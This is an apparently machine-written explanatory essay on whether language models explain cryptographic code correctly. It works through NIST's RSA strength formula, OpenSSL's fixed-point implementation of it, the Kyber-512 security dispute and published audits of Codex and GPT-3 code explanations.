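# Can a language model explain a numerical security formula? The accuracy of model-written explanations of cryptographic code

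## Security formulas, cryptographic code and what it means to explain them

Cryptographic software often has to report how strong a key is. A program passes the key's length to a function, which returns a number such as 112, which engineers read as "112 bits of security". The code that calculates this number tends to be short and hard to understand, with a few unexplained constants, a logarithm, a cube root and some rounding. People who come across it now paste it into a language model, the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask what each line does.

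The model usually replies with a comment on each line of the code. The comments read well but may be wrong, and the person asking often cannot tell, because someone able to check them would probably not have needed them. Checking them requires some knowledge of what the number counts, where the formula comes from and how a program carries out the arithmetic.

### Security strength in bits

Security strength in bits is the base-two logarithm of the estimated work of the best known attack. If the best attack takes about 2^80 operations, the strength is 80 bits. *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys* (Orman and Hoffman, 2004) describes the same calculation, using an estimate of the minimum number of operations an attacker must perform. It starts from a 1996 recommendation of 90 bits and adds about two-thirds of a bit a year, reaching roughly 96 bits in 2005.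 Because the scale is logarithmic, this increase allows for an attacker who can do 59 per cent more work each year.

Logarithms keep the figures short (2^112 has 34 digits), and they suit attacks where the total work is a product. If an attack runs for 2^40 rounds of 2^40 operations each, the total is 2^40 × 2^40 = 2^80 operations, so the bits add. If an attack has two successive stages of 2^40 operations each, the total is 2^40 + 2^40 = 2^41, one bit more than a single stage. If the second stage takes only 2^30 operations, it adds a negligible amount of work, and the total is about 2^40.001.

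So a pair of 40s can make 80 or 41. The numbers themselves do not settle which; that depends on what each one counts.

### The NIST formula for RSA

RSA is a public-key system that an attacker can break by factoring one large number, the modulus. For a modulus n bits long, Barker, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendation for Pair-Wise Key Establishment Using Integer Factorization Cryptography*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimate the maximum security strength E as

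E = (1.923 · (n ln 2)^(1/3) · (ln(n ln 2))^(2/3) − 4.69) / ln 2

Most of this is the estimated running time of the number field sieve, the fastest published classical method for factoring large RSA moduli. The usual estimate of the time it needs for a modulus N is

exp( ((64/9)^(1/3) + o(1)) · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

where o(1) stands for an error term that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The cube root of 64/9 is 1.923, which accounts for the first constant. A number n bits long is roughly 2^n, so its natural logarithm is roughly n ln 2, and that expression takes the place of ln N in both spots. Taking the natural logarithm of the running time removes the exponential. Dividing by ln 2 at the end converts a natural logarithm into a base-two one, which is to say into bits.

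For a 2,048-bit modulus, n ln 2 is about 1,419.6. Its cube root is 11.239, and its natural logarithm, 7.258, raised to the power two-thirds is 3.749. Multiplying 1.923 by 11.239 and 3.749 gives 81.02; subtracting 4.69 leaves 76.33; dividing by 0.693 gives a strength of 110.1 bits. Doubling the modulus length to 4,096 bits raises the strength only to 149.7 bits, and a length of 8,192 bits gives 201.7. Strength grows much more slowly than key length, which is why RSA keys are so long.

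The remaining constant, 4.69, lowers the strength by 4.69 / ln 2, or about 6.8 bits, at every modulus length, which is equivalent to dividing the estimated work by about 109. Barker and colleagues print the constant without deriving it. NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-2 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2023), the rulebook for laboratories that test cryptographic products, gives the same formula, also without a derivation.

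The arithmetic strongly suggests that someone calibrated the formula to an older estimate, using the constant in place of the unknown error term. Engineers long rated 1,024-bit RSA at 80 bits of security. For a 1,024-bit modulus, the formula gives 86.8 bits without the constant and 80.0 with it, and solving for the constant that makes the result exactly 80 gives 4.690. This is still an inference, so a model that presented it as NIST's stated reason would be making up the attribution, even if the inference is correct.

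Rounding is the first of two further details that make an implementation hard to explain. Barker and colleagues round E to the nearest multiple of eight to ease comparison with symmetric ciphers, whose keys usually fill a whole number of bytes. This raises E from 110.1 to 112 for 2,048-bit RSA and lowers it from 131.97 to 128 for 3,072-bit RSA. The value 131.97 is just below 132, the halfway point between 128 and 136, so a calculation that came out 0.04 too high would give 136 instead of 128.

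The formula also gives different values from NIST's own table for long keys. The *Implementation Guidance* reprints a table of comparable strengths that pairs a 15,360-bit modulus with 256 bits, but the formula on the same page gives 262.6, which rounds to 264. At 7,680 bits, the table gives 192 and the rounded formula gives 200. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because NIST offers the formula for lengths missing from the table, but code that uses the formula will return a different number from code that uses the table for the same key.

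### Fixed-point arithmetic

Code that computes this formula may use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the program multiplies each fraction by an agreed scale factor and stores the result as a whole number. With a scale factor of 1,000, it stores 1.923 as 1,923 and 2.5 as 2,500. Multiplying the two stored numbers gives 4,807,500. That product includes the scale factor twice, so the program divides by 1,000 once and keeps 4,807, which stands for 4.807. The exact product is 4.8075, but whole-number division discards the final 0.0005.

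The correction depends on the operation. Addition needs none, because 1,923 + 2,500 = 4,423, which correctly stands for 4.423. A cube root must be multiplied by 100. The program stores 8 as 8,000, whose cube root is 20, but the stored form of 2 is 2,000.

These corrections do not appear in the published formula, so a reader who compares it with the code line by line will find steps that seem unexplained. *master update* (Dale, 2018) added a function to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, that uses a scale factor of 2^18, so 1.923 appears in the code as 504,102, written in hexadecimal. An annotation is a misexplanation if it tells the reader something false about what the code does or why, such as treating 504,102 as a cryptographic quantity in its own right or a division by the scale factor as part of NIST's security estimate.

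### Four claims an explanation can make

An explanation of such a function mixes statements of very different kinds, and each kind needs its own evidence.

| Claim | A true example | A false example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a line computes | This step rounds to the nearest multiple of 8 | This step always rounds up | Reading or running the line |
| What the function returns | An estimated maximum strength in bits | The length of the private key | Running the function and knowing the unit |
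| Which published formula it implements | Appendix D of NIST SP 800-56B, revision 2 | The table of comparable strengths in SP 800-57 | Comparing code and publication |
| Whether the key is safe | NIST accepts 112 bits through 2030 | The key is secure because the function returns 112 | Facts outside the code |

A model can get one of these claims right and the next wrong, and an error in the claim about the published formula is easy to miss. The manual page for *BN_security_bits*, another OpenSSL function, also describes a return value in bits of security, but it takes its definition from SP 800-57, the source of NIST's table. Someone who explained one function using the other's source would match NIST's figures at 2,048 and 3,072 bits, the lengths people are most likely to try, but the mistake would show at 15,360 bits.

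Users probably care most about whether the key is safe, which is the claim the code can do least to support. Barker and colleagues call their figure a maximum, meaning that the modulus can support that much strength if everything else is in order. For example, a product can generate long keys from too little randomness, in which case NIST's *Implementation Guidance* requires its certificate to warn that the available entropy modifies the strength of the keys. A function that takes only the length of the modulus as input cannot detect this.

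NIST requires at least 112 bits of security through 2030 and at least 128 bits after that, and a key must meet the requirement in force at the end of the period for which the data must stay secret. A 2,048-bit key that protects a ten-year secret from 2026 onwards therefore falls short, although the function still returns 112. The number field sieve estimate also leaves out quantum computers. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, an online guide to key sizes, warns that practical quantum computing would significantly affect strength estimates for RSA. According to AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025), a security vendor's summary, a NIST draft would disallow RSA after 2035 at every security strength.

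An explanation's accuracy, completeness and confidence are also worth distinguishing. Accuracy is the share of its checkable statements that are true. Completeness is the share of what a reader needs to know that the explanation covers. Confidence is how certain the wording makes each statement sound, regardless of how well supported it is.

Explanations of the constant 4.69 show how accuracy and completeness can conflict. "This line subtracts 4.69" is accurate but nearly useless. "This line subtracts 4.69, a value derived from the number field sieve" adds an origin for the value with equal certainty, but neither NIST publication supports it. "This line subtracts 4.69, which lowers the result by 6.8 bits; NIST does not explain the value" is accurate, fairly complete and as confident as the evidence warrants. A model can score perfectly on accuracy by only paraphrasing the syntax, whereas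 trying to give reasons risks an error at every line.

Measuring accuracy as the share of correct statements also has a weakness, because some statements matter more than others. If the user needed to understand the rounding, thirty correct comments about variable declarations do not make up for one wrong comment about it.

### The Kyber-512 dispute

Specialists also struggle with this kind of arithmetic. The best-documented recent case concerns Kyber, an encryption scheme that NIST selected in 2022 to withstand quantum computers and standardised in 2024 as ML-KEM. Its smallest version, Kyber-512, had to meet a minimum security level. Bernstein (2020), in *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, quotes the rule that an attack must need resources "comparable to or greater than" those of a key search on a cipher with a 128-bit key, such as AES-128. NIST estimates that this search takes about 2^143 bit operations,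 or roughly 2^15 for each of the 2^128 possible keys.

Kyber-512 is close to that minimum. Moody (2022), in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms*, acknowledged on behalf of NIST that by a plain count of operations it might fall a few bits short. But the best attacks also need enormous amounts of memory, and NIST thought Kyber-512 was unlikely to fall below the minimum once the work of using that memory was included. A week later, Moody's colleague Ray Perlner responded to a recent attack paper's estimate that breaking Kyber-512 takes 2^137 bit operations, which is six bits below the minimum. That estimate uses the RAM model, which counts fetching a bit from a gigantic memory as no more work than any other operation. Perlner wrote that a realistic treatment of memory would add something like 20 to 40 bits, a range he took from the design teams of two competing schemes, NTRU and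 NTRU Prime.

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer and co-author of NTRU Prime, asked the same day whether NIST was really adding 137 and 40 to get 2^177. Ten months later, in *Kyber security level?*, a thread on NIST's public mailing list, he accused NIST of this outright and called the 40 bits an exaggeration that the NTRU Prime document did not support (Bernstein, 2023). In a linked blog post, he said more bluntly that NIST had multiplied two amounts of work that it should have added.

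The attack in question repeats one step, an iteration, a vast number of times. In each iteration it performs some bit operations and fetches some data from memory. The NTRU Prime team had estimated, for one of its own parameter sets, 2^129 iterations and a memory cost equal to 2^169 bit operations. The difference, 40 bits, is the price of memory for one iteration. A RAM-model total such as 2^137, however, already includes all the bit operations inside the iterations. Adding 40 bits to that total charges for a full memory access at every bit operation. Bernstein later wrote out the two calculations, which in words come to this:

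- correct: iterations × (memory cost per iteration + bit operations per iteration)
- NIST's, on Bernstein's reading: iterations × memory cost per iteration × bit operations per iteration

He illustrated the damage with the Kyber team's older figures of 2^118 iterations and 2^151 bit operations in total, or 2^33 operations per iteration. Scaling the NTRU Prime estimate to Kyber-512 makes memory equivalent to another 2^154 bit operations, or 2^36 per iteration. Adding the two per-iteration figures gives a total of 2^118 × (2^33 + 2^36), or about 2^154.2. Adding 40 to the exponent 151 instead gives 2^191, which is more than a hundred billion times as large.

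Perlner replied that Bernstein was wrong and that 151 and 154 were not comparable. The 151 includes some correction factors for the attack's real running time but not memory, while the 154 includes memory but not those factors. The proper baseline for 154 was therefore 118, and 154 − 118 = 36, which is close to 40. Several of the missing factors, such as how often the attack calls its main subroutine, increase the memory overhead in proportion. Perlner also said that NIST did not regard 2^191 as an accurate estimate and had cited NTRU Prime as one imperfect source among several.

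Chris Peikert, a specialist in lattice cryptography, Kyber's field, sided with NIST and offered a toy example. Suppose an algorithm works on 2^9 bits and fetching each bit takes 2^6 operations. Memory access then takes 2^9 × 2^6 = 2^15 operations, and underestimating the number of bits fetched means underestimating this total by the same factor. Peikert called Bernstein's accusation categorically incorrect and asked him to withdraw it.

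Bernstein answered that nobody disputed this. More iterations mean more memory accesses, and multiplication is right in that case. The objection was about bit operations within an iteration.

The disagreement is therefore about how to divide the 33 bits between the Kyber team's iteration count and its total. Some of those bits may be extra iterations, which increase memory costs, and the rest work inside each iteration, which does not. The total stays near 2^154 if all 33 bits are work inside the iterations, but rises to about 2^187 if they are all extra iterations. As an illustration, a split of 8 bits for extra iterations and 25 for work inside them gives 2^126 × (2^25 + 2^36), or about 2^162. Nobody in the thread published the actual split. Oscar Smith, another participant, tried a version with 2^25 operations and a memory cost of 2^30 per iteration, found that memory added only five bits,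 and asked either side to correct the inputs. Peikert conceded that he had seen no detailed calculation of the effect and would welcome one, though NIST's conclusion looked plausible to him.

Bernstein seems to have the better case on the sum itself. NIST's message did add the 40 bits to a RAM-model figure, and Perlner's defence supports a different calculation. But the defence also shows that 154 is probably too low, and NIST's conclusion did not depend on all 40 bits. Six would be enough if the attack estimate of 2^137 was right. With the 16 bits of further uncertainty that Perlner mentioned, 22 would be needed, which is just above the bottom of the range from 20 to 40.

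John Mattsson of Ericsson considered it practically irrelevant whether Kyber-512's security is slightly above or below that of AES-128, because the attacks need impractical amounts of memory. Mattsson was discussing whether the scheme is safe to use, while Bernstein was discussing whether a published calculation is correct, and much of the thread consists of people answering one question with arguments about the other. Daniel Apon, who criticized Bernstein sharply throughout, still wrote that there was "clearly" no community consensus on the full memory-cost argument.

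The estimates kept changing afterwards. In December 2023, John Schanck explained in *Structure of memory access in sieving* that other cryptanalysts had found a significant error in his estimate of memory traffic, which he corrected from 2^152 to 2^142 short-distance bit moves. He added that nothing in his analysis suggested Kyber-512 was weaker than AES-128. Bernstein (2024) pointed to a new attack by Zhao, Ding and Yang that, in his view, made the memory costs "practically disappear". CRYPTREC (2026), Japan's programme for evaluating cryptography, judged that ML-KEM's parameter sets provide adequate margins against known classical and quantum attacks.

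## A line-by-line reading of OpenSSL's RSA strength function

Until October 2018, OpenSSL rated an RSA key by comparing its length with a short list of thresholds. A modulus of at least 3,072 bits got 128 bits of security, one of at least 7,680 bits got 192, and lengths in between got the lower figure. Dale (2018), in *RSA security bits calculation*, replaced the thresholds with NIST's formula, which raised the rating of a 4,096-bit key from 128 to 152 and that of a 2,000-bit key from 80 to 112. The formula was still provisional, since Barker, Chen and colleagues (2019) did not publish the final version of *NIST SP 800-56B Rev. 2* until March 2019.

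OpenSSL uses these numbers to reject keys below a minimum strength, which an administrator can set by choosing a security level. Level 5, for example, requires 256 bits of strength. In *Query minimum RSA key size?*, a message to the OpenSSL users' list, Viktor confirms that level 2 is enough to disable 1,024-bit RSA.

Dale's change added 128 lines to the RSA code, many of them comments. The new code defines two scale constants, four numerical constants, three helper functions and a main function that combines them.

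### The scale factor and the four constants

The scale factor is 2^18 (262,144), written in the code as `1 << 18`. Dale's comment gives three conditions for it. It must be a power of two, because the logarithm routine assumes one. Its exponent must be a multiple of three, which makes the scale factor's cube root a whole number. It must also be small enough that the product of two scaled numbers fits into 64 bits. The next exponent that meets the first two conditions is 21, but the function's largest product would then overflow for moduli longer than about 54,000 bits.

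The next four constants are in hexadecimal, where each place is worth sixteen times the place to its right, so `0x07b126` equals 7 × 65,536 + 11 × 4,096 + 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 6, or 504,102. Dividing a constant by the scale factor gives the number it represents.

| Name in the code | Hexadecimal | Decimal | Divided by 2^18 | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `log_2` | `0x02c5c8` | 181,704 | 0.693146 | natural logarithm of 2 |
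| `log_e` | `0x05c551` | 378,193 | 1.442692 | base-two logarithm of e |
| `c1_923` | `0x07b126` | 504,102 | 1.922997 | 1.923 |
| `c4_690` | `0x12c28f` | 1,229,455 | 4.689999 | 4.69 |

All four are slightly too small, because each drops the fraction left over after scaling. For example, 1.923 × 262,144 is 504,102.912.

The names of the two logarithm constants are misleading. The subscript on a logarithm is normally its base, so `log_2` looks like a base-two logarithm and `log_e` like a natural one. Here the subscript is the number whose logarithm the constant holds, so `log_2` is the natural logarithm of 2 and `log_e` is the base-two logarithm of e (1.4427). The comment that sets out NIST's formula further down uses `log_e(2)` in the ordinary sense, for the natural logarithm of 2, so `log_e` means different things in the code and the comment. Short comments beside the constants give their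 true values, but a model sees them only if the user pastes in the whole file rather than just the main function.

### Multiplication, cube root and logarithm

The helper `mul2` multiplies two stored numbers and divides the product by the scale factor. The 2 in its name presumably refers to the two operands.

The cube root helper, `icbrt64`, uses whole-number arithmetic to find the root one binary digit at a time, in 22 passes. Each pass doubles the running answer r and calculates 3r(r + 1) + 1, which is the gap between r³ and (r + 1)³. It then shifts that gap to the current binary position. If what remains of the original number is at least as large as the shifted gap, the function subtracts the shifted gap and adds 1 to r.

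If the input is 27, for example, the first 20 passes change nothing because the number is too small to reach those positions. On pass 21 the gap is 1, and one unit at that position is worth 8, so the helper subtracts 8, leaving 19, and r becomes 1. On the last pass r doubles to 2. The gap between 2³ and 3³ is 19, which equals the amount left, so r increases to 3.

Before returning, the helper multiplies the root by `cbrt_scale`, which is 4,096, or 2^12. Any fixed-point cube root needs this kind of correction, because taking the root also shrinks the scale factor. Here the cube root of the stored number, 2^18 × X, is 64 × ∛X, but the rest of the function uses values scaled by 2^18, so the result is too small by a factor of 2^12. The exponent appears in the code as `2 * 18 / 3`, and the leading 2 is the only hint that the constant is the square of the scale factor's cube root.

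Because the helper rounds the root down to an integer before multiplying, the cube root it returns can only change in steps of 1/64. One step changes the final answer by about 0.043 bits, far more than any of the errors in the constants.

`ilog_e` computes the natural logarithm by first finding a base-two logarithm. It halves its input until the value lies between 1 and 2, adding 1 to the logarithm for each halving. It then finds the fractional part by repeatedly squaring the value. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so if the square reaches 2, the next binary digit of the logarithm is 1, and the function halves the value before squaring again. Otherwise the digit is 0. Eighteen squarings give eighteen binary digits, the most the scale factor allows.

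For a 1,024-bit modulus, the input is about 709.78. Halving it nine times gives 1.3863, so the whole part of the logarithm is 9. The first square is 1.92, which is less than 2, so the first binary digit of the fraction is 0. The next four squares all reach 2, so the next four digits are 1. These five digits, 0.01111 in binary, equal 0.46875. The remaining digits bring the logarithm to 9.4712.

The helper's last step converts the base-two logarithm to a natural logarithm by dividing it by `log_e`, the base-two logarithm of e: 9.4712 / 1.4427 = 6.565. Both numbers are stored multiplied by the scale factor, which would cancel in the division, so the code first multiplies the numerator by the scale factor again to keep the result scaled.

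### The main function

The main function, `rsa_compute_security_bits`, takes only a whole number n, the length of the modulus in bits. To test it on a 2,048-bit "key", Dale's code in OpenSSL's tests fills 256 bytes with the hexadecimal value 80. The resulting number is divisible by 128, so it would be useless as an RSA modulus, and according to a comment in the test, such numbers generally lack the properties RSA needs. The function still returns 112 because the number is 2,048 bits long.

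The function first looks up the key length. For 2,048, 3,072, 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 bits, it returns 112, 128, 152, 176 and 200 without calculating anything. It then checks for extreme lengths, returning 1,200 for 687,737 bits or more and 0 for fewer than 8.

For any other length, the code uses the formula. It first multiplies n by `log_2`. This multiplication doesn't need `mul2` because n is an unscaled whole number, so the product carries the scale factor only once. The result, x, is n ln 2 in stored form, and `ilog_e` computes its natural logarithm, `lx`.

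NIST's formula multiplies the cube root of n ln 2 by the logarithm of n ln 2 raised to the power two-thirds. The code has no routine for that power and does not need one, because

a^(1/3) · b^(2/3) = (a · b²)^(1/3)

The function multiplies x by `lx` twice and takes one cube root of the product, so the exponent 2/3 does not appear in the code.

The code then multiplies by 1.923, subtracts 4.69 and divides by ln 2. The scale factor should cancel in this division because the function is about to return a plain number of bits. The code correctly multiplies by the scale factor before the division inside `ilog_e`, but not before this one.

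The last line is `return (y + 4) & ~7`. The `& ~7` sets the three lowest binary digits to zero, which rounds down to a multiple of eight. Adding 4 first makes the result round to the nearest multiple instead, with halfway cases going up. So 75 becomes 79 and then 72, while 76 becomes 80 and stays there.

At this stage y is already a whole number, because the division dropped its fraction. Dropping the fraction before rounding doesn't affect the result, because the rounding switches from one multiple to the next at whole numbers, such as 76, 84 and 132. A value just below 132 is still below it after losing its fraction.

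### The calculation for a 1,024-bit key

A 1,024-bit modulus is not in the lookup, so it passes through every step.

| Step | Stored number | Stands for | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| n ln 2 | 186,064,896 | 709.7813 | 709.7827 |
| Natural logarithm of that | 1,720,967 | 6.56497 | 6.56496 |
| Product under the cube root | about 8.019 billion | 30,590.72 | 30,590.70 |
| Cube root | 8,196,096 | 31.2656 | 31.2749 |
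| Times 1.923 | 15,761,064 | 60.1237 | 60.1417 |
| Minus 4.69 | 14,531,609 | 55.4337 | 55.4517 |
| Divided by ln 2 | 79 | 79 | 79.9999 |
| Rounded | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Nearly all of the error comes from the cube root. The helper returns 2,001 as the cube root of 8.019 billion, discarding a fraction of about 0.6. The code's answer is 79.97 before the last division drops the fraction.

Every constant is slightly too low, but the logarithm comes out slightly too high because `ilog_e` divides by one of those constants. An annotation saying that each step errs downwards would therefore be false, even though it sounds sensible.

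More accurate arithmetic would still give 79 before the final rounding. The pseudonymous programmer polarathene (2020), in *RSA security strength in relation to modulus size*, calculated the formula in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and got 79.99990535893299, which also truncates to 79. The familiar figure of 80 bits for 1,024-bit RSA therefore depends on the final rounding.

### Comments that sound right and are wrong

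A fluent annotation of this function can go wrong in many places. The comments in the left column of the next table are invented examples, not model output. Most of them come from assuming that a name in the code accurately describes what it refers to, a habit that experiments have studied directly.

| Plausible comment | What the code does |
|---|---|
| `cbrt_scale` is the cube root of the scale factor | That root is 64. The constant is 4,096, the factor missing from a scaled cube root |
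| `log_e` is a natural logarithm | It holds the base-two logarithm of e, about 1.4427 |
| `log_2` is a base-two logarithm | It holds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.6931 |
| `mul2` doubles its input | It multiplies two scaled numbers and removes one scale factor |
| `icbrt64` returns the cube root of its input | It returns the whole-number root times 4,096, so an input of 27 gives 12,288 |
| The function computes a 2,048-bit key's strength from the formula | It looks up 112 and never reaches the formula |
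| The last line rounds down to a multiple of 8 | It rounds to the nearest multiple, so 79 becomes 80 |
| The function returns 0 below 8 bits because such keys are insecure | The source gives no reason, but 8 is the shortest length at which the formula is not negative |
| RSA strength levels off at 1,200 bits | The formula keeps rising, but the function stops using it there because its results become unreliable |

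The consequences of believing these comments vary widely. Suppose a maintainer accepts the comment about `cbrt_scale` and changes the constant to 64 to match. For a 1,024-bit key, the cube root would be 0.49 instead of 31.27. The code would multiply this by 1.923 and then subtract 4.69 from the smaller result. Because the code uses unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative, the subtraction would wrap around to an enormous value. After the remaining steps, the function would return 27,032 bits of security, an error somebody would notice.

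Acting on the comment about `log_e` would be worse. If the maintainer mistook the constant for the natural logarithm of 2 and replaced 1.4427 with 0.6931, the logarithm of 709.78 would be 13.66 instead of 6.56, and the function would rate 1,024-bit RSA at 136 bits. That looks like an ordinary answer, but it is higher than the 128 bits the function returns for 3,072-bit RSA, even though level 2 disables 1,024-bit keys.

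The comment about rounding is misleading even if nobody changes the code. A reader who believed it would expect 72 for a 1,024-bit key and might look for a bug when the function returned 80. The comment is partly correct, because `& ~7` does round down. An explainer who recognised that common idiom but overlooked the `+ 4` would make this error.

By contrast, the mistake in the comment about 2,048-bit keys has no effect a user could observe. The formula gives the same values as the 2018 lookup for all five key lengths in the lookup, so a person could find the mistake only by reading the code, not by running the function.

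The reasons for the two checks on extreme lengths are harder to settle. At 7 bits the formula gives about −0.4, which in this code would wrap around in the same way as the faulty cube root. The lower check is probably meant to prevent this, but Dale's comments do not discuss it, so a careful explanation would mark that purpose as an inference. The comments do give a reason for the upper check, which concerns the accuracy of the arithmetic, not how hard RSA is to break.

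### Misleading comments written by people

The comment above the main function gives NIST's formula in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and its brackets do not balance. The part with the logarithm reads `(log_e(nBits \cdot log_e(2))^{2/3}`, with three opening brackets and two closing ones. A reader has to guess where the missing bracket belongs, and for a 1,024-bit key the guesses lead to very different results:

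- If the power applies to the whole logarithm, the formula gives 80.0 bits.
- If it applies to n ln 2 inside the logarithm, the formula gives 101.5 bits.
- If the missing bracket closes after the 4.69, so that the subtraction comes before the multiplication, the formula gives −29.3 bits.

The comment alone is not enough to choose between the readings, although the negative answer is clearly wrong. The code resolves the ambiguity because it multiplies by the complete logarithm twice before taking the cube root, so the power of two-thirds applies to the whole logarithm. A model that explained the comment without reading the code might argue persuasively for the incorrect answer of 101.5.

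In another comment, Dale gives 699,668 bits as the first length with an incorrect result, but a parenthesis there apparently means that a result one step too low does not count as incorrect. Some shorter lengths do give such results. In the message accompanying the change, Dale reports that the function returns the next smaller multiple of eight for 270 of the lengths from 1 to 100,000.

The claim in the same message that none of these low results occurs near a commonly selected length seems wrong. For a 3,074-bit modulus, two bits longer than a very common size, the exact formula gives 132.008, which rounds to 136. The code's cube root is imprecise enough to lower the value to 131.99, so the function drops the fraction and returns 128. At 3,075 bits it also returns 128 instead of 136. The error does almost no practical harm, because people choose 3,072-bit keys, which the lookup handles,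 and because it understates the strength. But an annotation that repeated the message would repeat an apparent mistake by the person who wrote the code.

A later version of polarathene's notes also contains a rounding discrepancy. The notes include a function that rounds to the nearest multiple of eight, as described in its comment, but the output printed above it lists 136 for 3,072 bits and 208 for 8,192. Rounding 131.97 and 201.7 to the nearest multiple of eight gives 128 and 200. Every value in the list is consistent with rounding up, so the list probably came from an earlier version of the code.

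Documentation can go out of date in the same way. According to Viktor's message, level 5 prohibits RSA keys shorter than 15,360 bits. That follows from the old thresholds, under which no shorter key could reach a strength of 256. The formula gives 252.7 for a 14,000-bit modulus, and the function rounds this up to 256. If the level check only compares that result with 256, the key passes despite the documented limit.

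The old threshold code also contained an error. Caswell's *Correct value for BN_security_bits()* changed a threshold of 7,690 bits to the 7,680 in NIST's standard. Until then, the code placed a key of exactly 7,680 bits in the band below and returned 128 instead of 192. Because the two numbers differ by only one digit, a model that knew the standard well could easily have described the faulty line as checking for 7,680, which would have hidden the error from anyone relying on the explanation.

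### The 2021 version

Dale knew that NIST's formula and table disagree for long keys. The expected value for a 15,360-bit modulus in the 2018 tests is 264, and a comment beside it notes that NIST lists 256. In 2021 OpenSSL's developers decided to follow the table and added lookup entries of 192 for 7,680 bits and 256 for 15,360 bits. OpenSSL's *rsa*, the record of that change, gives the mismatch between formula and table as the reason.

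With these entries alone, a key slightly shorter than 7,680 bits would have received a higher rating than a 7,680-bit one, because the formula already rounds to 200 from about 7,660 bits. To prevent this, the developers capped the result at 192 for lengths up to 7,680 bits and at 256 for lengths up to 15,360. In a comment, they describe the cap as applying to the two values where the function overestimates, but the lookup handles those two lengths, and the caps only affect lengths just below them. A third cap, of 1,200 for longer keys, never has any effect because the function returns before a result could reach that figure.

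Above each of the two lengths, the formula takes over again:

| Modulus length | Formula, unrounded | Thresholds before 2018 | 2018 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 108.9 | 80 | 112 | 112 |
| 4,096 | 149.7 | 128 | 152 | 152 |
| 7,680 | 196.3 | 192 | 200 | 192 |
| 7,681 | 196.3 | 192 | 200 | 200 |
| 15,360 | 262.6 | 256 | 264 | 256 |
| 15,361 | 262.6 | 256 | 264 | 264 |

In the 2021 version, one extra bit of modulus therefore raises the reported strength from 192 to 200 bits. The jump comes from joining two NIST estimates that differ at that point, not from any attack becoming 256 times harder, so any cryptographic reason given for it would be made up.

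The change also means that the previously harmless mistake about the lookup can now lead to a wrong answer. "The function computes the strength from the formula" predicts the right number for every common length in the 2018 version. In the 2021 version, it predicts 200 for a 7,680-bit key, but the function returns 192. A model that learned from discussions of the older code could give an explanation that was once accurate, and readers couldn't tell from the wording that it was out of date.

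In the FreeBSD operating system's copy of OpenSSL's *rsa_lib.c*, which has a copyright notice running to 2023, the function is named `ossl_ifc_ffc_compute_security_bits`. The abbreviations `ifc` and `ffc` stand for integer factorisation cryptography and finite field cryptography. According to a new comment, NIST uses the same formula for certain Diffie–Hellman groups, which two parties use to agree on a secret key, so "Calculates the strength of an RSA key" now describes only part of what the function does. The lookup and the caps are the same as in the 2021 change, and the bracket is still missing. It is also missing from the copy of OpenSSL's *rsa lib* in the code repository of Google's Flutter project.

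An explanation also has to fit the right library. LibreSSL began as a copy of OpenSSL, and both libraries report the figure through a function called *RSA_security_bits*. Their manual pages describe the result in much the same terms. But LibreSSL still uses the thresholds, so it returns 128 for the same 4,096-bit key, while OpenSSL returns 152.

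## Audits of how often model-written explanations are right

The wrong comments in the table above are invented, so they show where an explanation can fail but not how often. Measuring the failure rate is slow because people who know the programming language have to check real explanations against the code. In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) asked Java experts to grade summaries of short pieces of code, and a single summary took them half an hour or more.

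Audits therefore tend to be small, and they differ in what they count. An explanation with nine true statements and one false one scores 90 per cent if graders count statements and zero if they mark the whole explanation as right or wrong.

### Early trials with Codex, GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) graded code explanations written by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. They had Codex explain four short, beginner-level Python programs step by step, five times each. All four researchers discussed every explanation together and agreed to be strict, marking a line wrong if it gave "less than or equal to x" where the code tested for "less than x". By that standard, a comment that OpenSSL's function returns 0 for keys of 8 bits or fewer would also be wrong, since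 the check applies only below 8.

Eighteen of the 20 explanations covered every part of the code, but only 117 of their 174 lines (67.2 per cent) were right. Most of the errors concerned comparisons and branches. Codex often described the test `speed > 100` as checking whether the speed was less than 100. It also left out the "otherwise" from branches that a program reaches only when an earlier test fails, and it sometimes wrote that the program ends where only a loop ends. The low figure partly reflects the strict grading rule, because many graders would forgive a missing "otherwise", though a reversed comparison would mislead any reader.

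The errors were very unevenly spread, appearing in every explanation of two of the programs and in none of the five explanations of a currency converter. Explanations averaged 8.7 lines, so if errors occurred independently from line to line, only about 3 per cent of explanations, or fewer than one of the 20, would have been error-free. At least five were. Codex was also running at its least random setting, so its five explanations of each program were probably much alike, and the sample is closer to four independent cases than to 174 independent lines.

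The 67.2 per cent figure is the share of lines that Codex explained correctly. Researchers still quote it, sometimes imprecisely. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) gives it as the share of whole explanations that were correct, but at most half of those were free of errors.

*Using GPT-3 to explain how code works* (Willison, 2022) describes a less formal trial by a working programmer. In one test, GPT-3 explained a short Python program that splits text into names, numbers and symbols, and Willison praised the explanation as really good and really clear. GPT-3 said that the setting `(?xm)`, at the start of the program's search pattern, allows the pattern to span several lines and include comments, which is the effect of the `x`. It didn't explain the `m`, which makes the symbol `$` match at the end of every line instead of only at the end of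 the text. Without the `m`, the program would return the words of a comment in the sample text as if they were identifiers.

Willison was more sceptical of GPT-3's answer to a database question. GPT-3 had written two queries, one using a subquery and the other a join, to find the rows of one table that have no counterpart in another. Willison asked which was more efficient and why. GPT-3's answer was the subquery, on the grounds that a join of this type returns every row of the left-hand table even where there is no match. Such joins do return every row, but this does not show which query runs faster, because database software rearranges queries before running them. Willison expected the software to handle the join efficiently and called the answer very misleading, though he reports no timings.

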